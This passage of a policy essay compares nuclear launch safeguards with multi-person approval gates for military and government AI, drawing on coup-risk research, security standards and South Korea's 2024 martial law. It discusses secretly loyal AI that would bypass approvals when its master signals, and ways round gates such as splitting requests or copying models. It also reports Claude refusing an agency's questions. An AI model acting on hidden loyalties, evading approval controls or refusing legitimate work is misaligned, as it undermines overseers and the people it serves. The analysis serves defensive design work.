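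Under Winnefeld's proposal, the president would still give the order alone, but the delay would leave hours in which a quorum could meet to confirm or cancel it. Winnefeld doesn't suggest such a review, and it would raise a new question about whether others could cancel an order that the president wanted to keep.

Blair wanted to remove the deadline. He proposed eliminating the silo-based missiles, ending launch on warning, adopting a no-first-use policy, and building command centres that could survive an attack and direct the submarines for months. He also wanted the secretary of defense to brief congressional leaders on war plans, and thought that no single reform was enough. Weaver has objected to a milder step, taking the missiles off alert. He told Knight-Boyle that their guidance systems often fail to restart, and that in a crisis each side would race to put its missiles back on alert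 and might strike if it finished first. Blair's plan avoids both problems because it leaves no silo missiles to restart, but it gives up the fastest part of the American force.

### India and Russia

A nuclear state can give the launch decision to a committee, as India has. Its government announced in 2003 that only a political council, chaired by the prime minister, may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. How the council would decide in a crisis is not public, and a dominant prime minister might decide alone. The delay from consulting a council is less of a problem for India because its stated policy is to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and it doesn't plan to launch before an enemy's warheads land.

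In Russia, the president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each have a briefcase connected to the command system, but outside experts disagree about whether the president needs one of the other two to issue a valid order. If he does, the second approver is someone he appointed, which is the same weakness Knight-Boyle finds in proposals to give the American secretary of defense that role.

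### Since the 2025 study

Knight-Boyle concluded that sole authority may be the best available system for as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that the only real solution is to eliminate them. Her evidence supports a more limited conclusion, that each reform has drawbacks and Congress is unlikely to pass any of them. It doesn't show that requiring a second approver only for first use would weaken deterrence much, and most of her strongest objections are about retaliation.

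The law has not changed since. *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, an early 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, counted 26 House and seven Senate cosponsors for the Markey-Lieu bill, and no hearings. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued that the American war with Iran had raised the risk because Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that might lead to an unwise use of nuclear weapons. They judged him from a distance, but sole authority makes one person's character matter more than it would under a quorum.

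Policy has moved toward giving the president more choices without adding anyone to the decision. In *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, Klippenstein (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that the department is increasing the president's nuclear options.

The war also gave some evidence of how far a president would respect a refusal by Congress. Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* that both houses passed a resolution on 23 June 2026 against continuing the war without their authorization, and that Trump ignored it. The comparison is imperfect because that kind of resolution lacks the force of law, which the Markey-Lieu bill would have. The bill would ban spending on a first strike, and Sirota thinks its main value may be in giving officers a clear legal reason to refuse. Even then, officers in the command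 centre would have only minutes to refuse an order from a president who had given the correct code.

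## What has been proposed for government AI, and which rules exist

In most uses of force short of a nuclear launch, leaders depend on far more people, who have far longer to object. During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, various military commanders refused their orders, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 list by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought worries that governments will replace people like these commanders with AI systems that never refuse, so it suggests that several people should approve the gravest orders given to such systems.

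### Singular loyalty

The fullest version of the argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It starts from the fact that even dictators need other people to fight, administer and work for them. Advanced AI could end that dependence. An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one leader or a small group over the law and the institution it serves.

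In one of their scenarios, this happens without anyone planning a coup. As tension with a rival country rises, the military hurries to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The manufacturers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots would carry out an illegal order.

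This story is invented, and it assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also expect pressure on governments to make their AI systems follow the law. But they point out that existing military AI follows instructions and leaves legal judgment to its human operators. That design is sensible while there are many operators, but it becomes more dangerous as their number falls.

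They treat secret loyalty, where someone has trained a system to serve a hidden master, as a separate danger. Requiring approvals helps much less against it, because a secretly loyal system could wait for approval like any other system until its master told it to act without approval. Approvals would restrain it only if it had no physical means of acting without them.

### Dividing command or sharing it

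Forethought's 2025 report recommends that no single person should control enough armed autonomous systems to stage a coup, and it describes two ways to arrange this. A military could divide command, so that junior officers each controlled a small group of weapons and a general could reach the whole force only through them. This would keep the existing chain of command and many people who could refuse orders. Alternatively, several people could share command of a large group of weapons that acted together, and orders to the group would take effect only after several people approved them. Larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

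Dividing command protects less than it seems to if a coup needs only a small part of the force. Suppose 100 officers each control one group of weapons, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to join a coup, independently of the others. The chance that enough officers are willing is about 0.2% if the coup needs 20 groups, but about 98% if it needs only five. The numbers are invented, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. A plotter would still have to find the willing officers without approaching one who would report him.

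Sharing command gives the same protection however many weapons a coup needs. If each of three approvers independently has the same 10% chance of approving an improper order, at least two will approve it 2.8% of the time. But a leader can replace three approvers much more easily than a hundred officers in the field. A military could combine the two arrangements, so that a plotter would have to win over both groups, but this would add delay.

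A court veto is weaker than requiring a court's approval, because an order goes ahead if the court does nothing. The veto causes little delay, but it helps only if the court learns of the order before the weapons carry it out. Forethought mentions the veto only briefly and does not say which court would have it or how quickly the court would have to decide.

The 2025 report expresses "significant uncertainty" about which rules would work best. It considers it hard to write rules that reliably prevent coups without greatly reducing productivity or hindering other goals, and it warns that burdensome rules are harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. The all-zero Minuteman code suggests that people who aren't seeking power will also weaken a burdensome safeguard. The report argues that even a removable safeguard would prevent some coup attempts, because many leaders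 might seize power only if they had an easy chance. This is plausible, but the report gives no evidence of how many potential coup leaders are opportunists.

The 2026 list gives little more detail about the design. It mentions "multi-party authorization schemes" once, among rules for autonomous weapons that its author would like more people to think through. Others include a limit on how much autonomous force one person may command, and geofencing, which keeps a weapon from working outside a set area. The list also shows how quickly military use of AI has moved. According to the list, Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, reportedly played a part in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting in the war with Iran. Its author accepts that some of the rules may slow adoption, and writes that protecting democracy "only matters if the democracy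 survives foreign competition." This repeats the "always" demand, and the author prefers rules that add real protection without taking away much capability.

### How an approval gate would work

Forethought does not describe how approvals would take effect. An approval gate would probably need six steps. Suppose an AI system directs a fleet of armed drones, and an officer asks it to move the fleet to a new area and let the drones fire there.

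1. The officer makes the request, and software decides whether it is grave enough to need the quorum. An officer who wanted to avoid the quorum could split the move into many small requests, so the software would have to add up related requests as well as judge each one.
2. The gate shows the approvers what the drones would do, where, for how long and against whom.
3. Each approver proves his or her identity, for example with a code card and a fingerprint. A card alone would prove only that someone has the card, as with the president's.
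4. The gate counts approvals from different people. If too few arrive before a deadline, it drops the request, so silence counts as refusal.
5. Once the gate has enough approvals, it sends the drones a permission that covers this action only and soon expires. A permission without these limits would resemble the president's universal unlock code.
6. The gate records the request, the description, each person's answer and the result, in a place where no single person can erase them. Refused requests deserve as much attention as approved ones, since an officer who keeps asking for something improper may be planning to get it another way.

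The description in the second step is probably the weakest point. If the AI system writes it, the approvers rely on the system they are supposed to check. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists commanders who defer to faulty AI planning advice among the risks of military AI. Three approvers who read the same faulty summary would be like the crews at Minot, who all trusted the same wrong schedule. Using simple software to produce the description from the actual commands would help, as would giving at least one approver information from another source.

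Simmons-Edler and colleagues also object to relying on labels such as "human-in-the-loop", because one weapon can switch between needing a person's authorization and acting by itself. Other systems only advise the people who fire weapons. Requiring approval before firing would not cover that advice, so a commander could personally approve every strike and still be following a machine's choice of targets.

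### Where the gate could sit

Developers could train the AI model itself to hold back until several people have agreed. Forethought suggests this for AI research that could serve good or bad ends, with models refusing to help without "explicit sign-off from several individuals." The advantage is that a model can recognise a serious request that nobody thought to list in advance. But Forethought says that developers still find it hard to make models resist determined attempts to trick them, and that technical staff often train models further in ways that could remove this behaviour. A model also can't verify by itself a message claiming that three generals have agreed.

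The gate could instead be part of the software around the model. The model would only propose an action, and a separate program would hold the credentials needed to carry it out. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI models, suggest approval software of this kind for operations on the models themselves. The model's persuasiveness would not affect such a program. The weak point is the program's administrator, who could switch the gate off, so changes to the program would need several approvers too. The gate also has to control every route to the weapons. Bellovin advised security designers to find the one path that every attacker must take, and software may not have one.

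An approval check built into the weapon would be closest to a permissive action link. A drone could reject any strike order that lacked a key only several people together could produce. Forethought wants a remote off-switch in autonomous weapons for a similar reason, and wants it "hard-coded" so that it doesn't depend on a neural network having learned the right behavior. An off-switch has its own always/never dilemma, because an enemy who learned how to use it could disable the whole force.

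Thiergart and colleagues also propose that the chips running the most sensitive AI models accept only programs with a valid cryptographic signature. A designer could extend this to require signatures from several people. The chip would then control which program runs but not what people later order it to do, so an approved model could still receive an improper order. Chip makers also have to build in such features years before anyone uses them. The draft adds that, on current chips, someone could combine individually authorized operations to steal data. Approvers face the same problem when an officer splits an improper request into parts that each look acceptable.

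Any gate that releases a key needs a way to divide it among the approvers. Some early PALs let two people each know half of a four-digit code, but either of them could find the other half in at most 100 guesses. Cryptographers have a better method, in which the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is 7 + 4*x*. The three approvers receive the line's values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can draw the line and read off 7. One approver alone learns nothing useful, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a special arithmetic so that not even the size of a share reveals anything about the secret.

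### The nearest existing rules

No known rule in force in the United States requires several people to approve an AI system's individual orders. Four rules or drafts come close in different ways.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it cover single orders? | How many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's dual-authorization control | Computer commands that an organization selects | Yes, for the commands selected | Two |
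| SL5 draft | Handling of AI models and their keys, and entry to secure areas | No, only access and handling | Two |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | Development, fielding and use of the weapons | Only through a general demand for human judgment | Three to approve a weapon, no number for using it |
| Human control of nuclear launch | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | One, the president |

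NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes a catalogue of security controls that American agencies and many companies use. Its dual-authorization control requires two authorized people to approve certain commands before a computer carries them out. Each organization chooses which commands, so an agency could apply the control to deleting its backups and never to an AI system's actions. NIST recommends rotating the approvers to make it less likely that two of them will conspire. It also tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two people when "immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety," which is the always/never dilemma, but leaves each organization to resolve it.

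Thiergart and colleagues build on this control in their March 2026 draft for Security Level 5 (SL5), a degree of protection meant to defeat the most capable governments. They assume attackers with a budget of up to a billion dollars. They want two people to approve operations on the most capable models and on the keys that protect them, with at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. They also want two authorized people present at all times in the areas where the models run. The draft therefore applies both the launch and storage versions of the nuclear two-person rule.

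These measures would make it harder for one executive to steal a model or secretly retrain it, including to give it a secret loyalty. They would not stop a general from giving an improper order to a model that nobody has tampered with. Thiergart and colleagues would preserve speed by letting AI models run research experiments in confined environments without full human review of the code, while keeping the strict rules for the systems that hold the models. The draft comes from a non-profit group and is not binding.

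The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Some kinds of autonomous weapon also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. So the Pentagon already requires several approvers to develop and field some autonomous weapons, but one operator may be enough to use them. The directive is also only a department policy. According to Forethought's list, the Pentagon could rescind it at any point, and nothing specifically regulates general-purpose AI systems in the military.

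The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. This commitment covers individual orders but requires only one person to decide, so sole presidential authority would satisfy it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon fought its AI supplier, Anthropic, over a different kind of check, contractual limits on how it could use the company's models. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the department wanted to use the models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, while Anthropic insisted on keeping some limits and spoke publicly about its concerns. On 3 March, Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the department to keep the company's products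 out of defence contracts.

Anthropic sued under both laws and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California ruled the designation under one law unlawful. The judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might introduce unwanted functions into a product. The Washington majority also thought the department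 acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

The department's main argument was about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. The evidence was weaker than that finding suggests. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivering it. The court considered it sufficient that Anthropic had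 trained the model and could in theory send updates.

This affects where to put an approval gate. A model that waits for several approvals refuses an order until they arrive. If a supplier trained its model to do this without being asked, the Pentagon could plausibly call the behaviour an unwanted function under the Washington court's broad reading. A gate that the Pentagon ordered itself, with its own officials as approvers, should not have this problem. In the Anthropic dispute, the approver was in effect a private company, so Knight-Boyle's objection to a veto by unelected officials applies more strongly.

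The dispute also weakens Forethought's argument, in its 2025 report, that terms of service are a durable safeguard because a government cannot change them by itself. The Pentagon did not change Anthropic's terms, but it could stop buying from the company. The California judge's order still blocked the designation under the first law, but the Washington ruling let the department keep excluding the company under the second. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling.

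### The defence bill for 2027

In its list, Forethought describes the annual defence bill as a good opening for new rules because Congress must pass one each year and accepts additions fairly easily. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force.

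The draft would write the directive's phrase about human judgment into law and specify more of what it requires. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. The weapons would also have to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. These requirements cover record-keeping, which is the last step of an approval gate, and something like an off-switch, but the committee did not ask for a second approver. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, while the office that would test whether the weapons behave as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

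The draft is stricter about nuclear weapons. It would forbid the use of AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. The quoted words also do not seem to prevent an AI system from assessing the warning that a president has about six minutes to act on. A human would still make the decision, but might rely on the AI system's assessment.

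None of this had become law by mid-November. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the House narrowly passed its version in July and Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's the same month in protest at the war with Iran. After the midterm elections, both parties still had to agree on a common text, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. Democrats were about to take control of both chambers, which may improve the chances of tighter rules in 2027.

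The Pentagon is meanwhile planning an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027, according to a 3 December memo reported in Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. A single command would be a convenient place to introduce a quorum of approvers for large operations. If it also gained direct control of the weapons, one officer would hold the kind of power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to divide.

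## Where the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI holds and where it fails

Supporters of approval gates can point to the nuclear record. American missile crews have needed several people to launch for about sixty years, and as far as the public knows nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority. It is tempting to conclude that a quorum could guard grave AI actions just as well. That conclusion depends on AI resembling nuclear weapons in the respects that made the nuclear safeguards work, and there are at least six of these:

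1. The dangerous act is rare and easy to tell apart from ordinary work.
2. The act has to pass through one point that somebody can lock.
3. Nothing bad happens while the approvers make up their minds.
4. The approvers understand what they are approving.
5. The people who might misuse the system rank below the approvers.
6. Other people still have to carry out the order, and some of them may refuse.

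Nuclear weapons never met all of these perfectly, but AI misses some of them by a much wider margin.

### An earlier comparison, with cyber operations

In 2017, Feaver and Geers similarly compared nuclear weapons with cyber operations, asking whether cyber commanders should have pre-delegated authority, as Eisenhower's generals did. Pre-delegation is roughly the opposite of a quorum because it removes approvers, but the case for either depends on how quickly harm arrives, how bad it is and whether senior people can follow events.

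The speed of cyberattacks seemed to favour delegating authority in advance. Feaver and Geers thought even that might be too slow and that defenders might need an automatic response, because an attack on a network can do its damage before a commander has collected any evidence. Elsewhere they write that cyber operations move at human speed, through many steps that a defender can spot. Both can be true, because an intruder may spend weeks getting into a network and then wreck it in a second.

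Leaders were cautious about giving away their authority partly because it is hard to know who is behind a cyber attack. A ballistic missile can be traced to where it was launched, while most investigations of hackers end at an abandoned computer that had itself been hacked. In 2008 malicious code got into the networks of US Central Command. Officials suspected a foreign intelligence service but could not establish which one, and the Pentagon responded with a worldwide ban on flash drives, which had carried the code in. Cyber attacks also did not threaten the country's survival, "at least not yet", so leaders had less reason to accept the risks of giving away their authority.

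They concluded that any pre-delegated authority should mainly cover defence. A defender can block malicious code without knowing who sent it, and system administrators can already do this without asking anyone. Striking back may damage the wrong computer, perhaps one that a hospital uses. They would let a commander do that kind of damage without consulting anyone only if there were no other way to stop a grievous attack. They also doubted that pre-delegation would stay limited to defence. Cold War pre-delegation spread beyond defensive weapons, and they thought the same was even more likely with cyber weapons, which do less harm than nuclear ones.

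For an AI system, this suggests requiring a quorum for attacks and letting defence run quickly. An attack that takes months to prepare loses little by waiting an hour for another signature. But Feaver and Geers assumed that people would do the preparation, and an AI system that could plan and carry out an intrusion in minutes would remove most of that spare time. Their judgment about harm dates from 2017 and has probably aged more than the rest of their argument.

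### Singling out the dangerous act

The United States has prepared for nuclear war since 1945 without fighting one, so an officer who receives a launch order knows at once that it is exceptional. But a government AI system may run all day, and some of its routine work looks much like its dangerous work.

The number of decisions alone is a problem. Feaver and Geers report that antivirus companies were collecting more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day. If an AI system had to decide what to do about each one, and one person spent a minute checking each decision, the checking would take about 200 people working full-time. With three approvers for each decision, it would take over 600.

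A grave act can also consist of steps that each look harmless. On the night of 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, which voted against the measure within hours. The court that later removed him from office found that his defence minister had told a military intelligence commander to locate the Speaker and 14 party leaders for possible arrest, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. The commander asked the civilian intelligence service for help. Police locate individuals every day, so the purpose of this request was clear only from the full list of names. Hong Jang-won, the service's deputy chief, received his orders from Yoon by phone. He did not carry them out because they made no sense to him, according to Won's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025). If someone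 had asked an AI system for the same locations one at a time, from different accounts, a gate that checked each request separately might have let them all through.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that actions that are harmless when people take them may do a lot of harm at an AI system's speed or scale, and that legislators did not write existing laws with the small decisions of billions of AI agents in mind. If designers copied their list of grave acts from those laws, the list would miss these actions.

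A gate can add up related requests, even from different people, to catch a harmful task split into small steps, but false alarms are a problem. In its written guidance, Anthropic tells its Claude models to think of each answer as a policy toward everybody who might send the same request, partly so that they can catch users who split a harmful task into "more innocuous-seeming chunks". Suppose a system takes a million actions a day, one of them grave, and the software always catches the grave one but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the harmless ones. The approvers would then get about 1,000 requests a day, of which one mattered. They would soon be approving by habit, which is roughly what happened with the checks at Minot.

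A rule requiring several approvers can only cover a small set of acts. Firing on people is easy to include because it has a physical effect that software can recognise regardless of the steps that led to it. Compiling a list of opponents is much harder to define, and an approval rule would probably miss much of that work.

### Finding something to lock

Permissive action links block a step that every detonation requires. Software can be copied, and the copy need not require anyone's approval to run. A stolen warhead leaves an empty space in a storage shelter that somebody may notice, but if an official copies an AI model, nothing is missing because the original keeps running with its approval requirement in place.

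Copies of a program still need other resources to work. Feaver and Geers describe how defenders deal with botnets, which are large groups of infected computers that take orders from a few servers. Although the malicious program exists in thousands of copies, defenders can disable the whole group by shutting down or taking over those servers. When American officials took down the Coreflood botnet in 2011, dealing with the servers was easier than removing the program from infected computers, because the Justice Department had to notify the users and the FBI had to get their authorization before any removal.

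An AI model is a harder case than a botnet because a capable copy may not need orders from a server. The lock therefore has to go on something the copy needs and cannot bring along. Weapons are the best candidate, since a drone that fires only with the approvers' joint key will not fire for a copy that lacks it. Data can sometimes work the same way. A stolen file of phone locations is out of date by the next day, so a copied model would need the live feed from the phone companies, which could refuse to release it without several approvals.

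Large data centres, like nuclear weapons, are physical things that can be locked, and the biggest models cannot run without them. Locks are less useful for smaller models, which run on equipment that many people own. For work such as writing propaganda or searching files that a government already holds, there may be nothing to lock.

### What happens while the approvers decide

A locked warhead harms nobody in peacetime, so the designers of nuclear safeguards could treat a lack of approval as a refusal. This is less true in war, and nuclear planners made exceptions where waiting was most dangerous. Feaver and Geers write that the case for pre-delegation was much stronger for air defence missiles with nuclear warheads than for offensive weapons. These missiles were useful for only a short time after a warning, and they would have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada, where an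 unauthorized shot would put less pressure on an enemy to escalate.

An AI system that runs conventional air defence has the same short time to decide and must decide far more often. If it waits for two officers to agree, the incoming missile may land first. Logistics is slower, but if an AI system that schedules an army's fuel, ammunition and blood stops because it can't reach its approvers, units may run short within days. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as "an automatically safe choice". Anthropic wrote this about everyday requests, but it applies more strongly to an army's supplies.

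Much of this difficulty goes away if the gate holds back one action while the rest of the system keeps running. A logistics system could wait for approval to divert a hospital's supplies to the front while it continued all other deliveries. Designers would have to decide, for each kind of action, what happens if nobody responds to a request for approval. An air defence system could keep shooting down incoming missiles under advance permission but need fresh approval to fire at the launchers. This resembles Feaver and Geers's distinction between blocking an attack and striking back.

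A coup is a harder case, because stopping the machines can help the plotters. In Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that a leader would not need the loyalty of a whole automated army. If 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to him and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. A robot army that stops whenever its approvers disagree would behave like that 90%.

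In Seoul, inaction helped the parliament because the president needed his soldiers to act. If he had controlled even a small force that obeyed him without question, the parliament would have needed other troops to defend it, and an approval requirement that held those troops back would have helped the coup. A rule could require fewer approvals to stop a renegade unit, but a leader who wanted to use force would then describe his opponents as renegades. Yoon justified martial law by saying that there were "anti-state forces" in the opposition parties. This problem doesn't seem to have a clean solution.

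### Whether the approvers know what they are approving

A president's nuclear order normally names a prepared plan, so the order is definite even if the president has little time to understand it. An order to an AI system might be as vague as "restore order in the capital", leaving the system to work out the steps.

Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, noticed a similar difference between air strikes and cyber attacks. A president can decide to bomb a factory at any time, he said, while a sophisticated cyber attack takes months or years of technical work. Feaver and Geers add that leaders can give sensible guidance about an air strike without knowing much about aerodynamics, but that confusion about hacking could make their decisions materially worse. An open-ended instruction to an AI system is probably closer to the hacking case, because the approvers know what result they want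 but have little idea what the system will do to achieve it.

South Korean ministers were in much the same position on the night of martial law. The Constitutional Court found that just before the declaration, Yoon briefly explained its purpose to the prime minister and nine other members of the Cabinet. He did not tell them details such as who would command the operation, or give them a chance to state their views. The court thought it difficult to call this deliberation.

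Approvers could approve limits on an AI system instead of its individual steps. For example, they might allow it to operate in one district for six hours, to use only unarmed drones, and to detain nobody. This would address one objection to asking for more detail, which is that nobody can list the system's steps in advance, and that anyone who could would have less need of the system. Feaver and Geers favour something similar for cyber operations. They write that if leaders work out guidance about the outcomes they want well before a crisis, they are more likely to get what they want "and not merely what they ask for."

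Limits of this kind work only as well as they are enforced, so a limit on firing should be built into the weapon, where the AI system cannot reinterpret it. If a limit is vague, such as "necessary force" anywhere in the country for a month, the approvers can hardly know what they have allowed.

### When the leader is the danger

The two-person rule and coded locks guard against officers, allies and thieves, but they don't constrain the president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. The nuclear record therefore offers almost no evidence about whether requiring several approvers can restrain a head of state. Yet the head of state is the main threat in the coup scenario that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

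South Korean law requires a Cabinet meeting before martial law, so that several people take part in the decision, but Yoon shows how a leader can satisfy such a rule on paper. According to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*, he first called in six Cabinet members to tell them his plan. He then summoned six more to reach a quorum and began when four of them had arrived. He never told the other seven. An appeals court found that he had violated the rights of nine ministers, including the two he called too late to attend.

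In effect, Yoon chose who attended. The rule also required the ministers only to deliberate, so he did not need their agreement. The Constitutional Court noted that the prime minister and the relevant ministers had not signed the declaration. It still took effect at once, because no mechanism blocked it without their signatures. Three days after the Assembly voted to lift martial law, Yoon signed a document that the prime minister and defence minister had already signed. The courts found that it was meant to suggest he had followed due process, and he later had it destroyed. The Supreme Court upheld the seven-year sentence in this case in July 2026, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

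If a quorum meets in front of the leader, each approver could also mistake the others' silence for agreement. Davidson draws on the book *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that coups succeed when people in the armed forces come to expect that everyone else will go along. One common tactic is to call the senior officers together, announce that all of them have agreed, and wait for objections. Each officer sees the others sitting quietly and concludes that the matter is settled. It would be safer for the approvers to answer separately, without seeing each other's answers, though an approver with doubts would then find it harder to learn that others share them.

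The Assembly, which did stop Yoon, also decided by vote. Lawmakers got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon could not choose the Assembly's members, and they could meet without him, so he could control the vote only by keeping them out of the chamber. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, testified that Yoon phoned to say there did not seem to be enough members for a vote yet and told him to break down the door and drag out the people inside. Yoon denied this before the Constitutional Court (JURIST, *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers*, 2025), but the court found that he had given the instruction.

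So an approval rule aimed at a leader needs approvers whom the leader cannot appoint, dismiss or keep away. Even those approvers might act too late. The Assembly acted about two and a half hours after the declaration, and a force of obedient machines might have taken the building by then. Davidson also describes a slower coup, in which a head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyal people over several years, as he thinks happened in Venezuela. Approvers drawn from those bodies would eventually stop being independent of the leader.

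### The officers who refused

Yoon's order to clear the Assembly failed partly because people would not carry it out. The helicopters carrying the special forces needed permission from a colonel, Kim Moon-sang, to enter Seoul's airspace. The first request reached him at 22:46, nineteen minutes after Yoon declared martial law. He refused it and two more because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. Won estimates that his refusals delayed the operation by 40 minutes.

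Other officers resisted in different ways. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring the lawmakers out but told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, the chief lawyer of the army's 1st Corps, advised that the declaration was unconstitutional, and the corps sent no troops, though others did. Kwak sent his special forces to the building but said afterwards that he had refused to drag the lawmakers out because it was clearly illegal, as Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) reports. He had asked his field commanders about firing warning shots or cutting off the electricity, and they said no, according to The Asia Business Daily. All of them were risking their careers. Witnesses in The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun Commands Martial Law* say the defence minister warned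 commanders that he would treat disobedience as insubordination.

These officers deserve only part of the credit. The helicopters landed at about 23:40 and the Assembly voted at 01:02, so the soldiers had about 82 minutes to stop the vote and failed. They failed partly because citizens, lawmakers and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances, as Regan, Seo and Bae describe in *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (2026). Kyunghyang Shinmun also mentions snow, and pilots who seem to have had little time to prepare. Kwak told his story three days later on an opposition lawmaker's YouTube channel, when he had good reason to stress the order he refused over the one he obeyed.

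Many people also obeyed Yoon and his commanders. All seven lawyers in the counterintelligence command's legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers, but troops still entered the commission, took the phones of the staff on duty and photographed its computer system. The national police chief did not help arrest anyone, but he sent officers to block the Assembly. According to Newsday, the Constitutional Court later ruled that he could not stay in his post because he had knowingly carried out unlawful orders. The courts are still considering some of the facts. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, and he maintains that he only meant to warn the opposition. The appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

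The Constitutional Court thought the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police did their duties passively, which seems about right. None of these people had a formal veto, but enough of them were slow, doubtful or unwilling that the lawmakers voted before the operation could stop them. Colonel Kim did not have to judge whether martial law was legal, since it was enough that he got no proper answer to an ordinary question. An automated airspace system might have prompted for the same information and accepted whatever the pilot typed in.

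If AI systems did these officers' jobs, a formal quorum would become more necessary, because few other people would be left to object. But a small quorum would be a poor replacement for the officers. Suppose that an improper order succeeds only if ten officers each do their part, and that each has a 20% chance of refusing. All ten comply about 11% of the time. Now suppose that machines replace the ten, and any two of three approvers can authorize the order. If each approver also has a 20% chance of refusing, the order goes through about 90% of the time. To bring that down to 11%, each approver would have to refuse about 80% of the time.

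These numbers are invented, and they make the chain of officers look somewhat better than it is. In Seoul, other units could step in when one held back, so no single refusal was decisive. A long chain also stops more proper orders. If each officer wrongly refuses one proper order in a hundred, a chain of ten stops almost 10% of them. Still, the comparison suggests why three approvers at the top cannot simply replace a few hundred people lower down.

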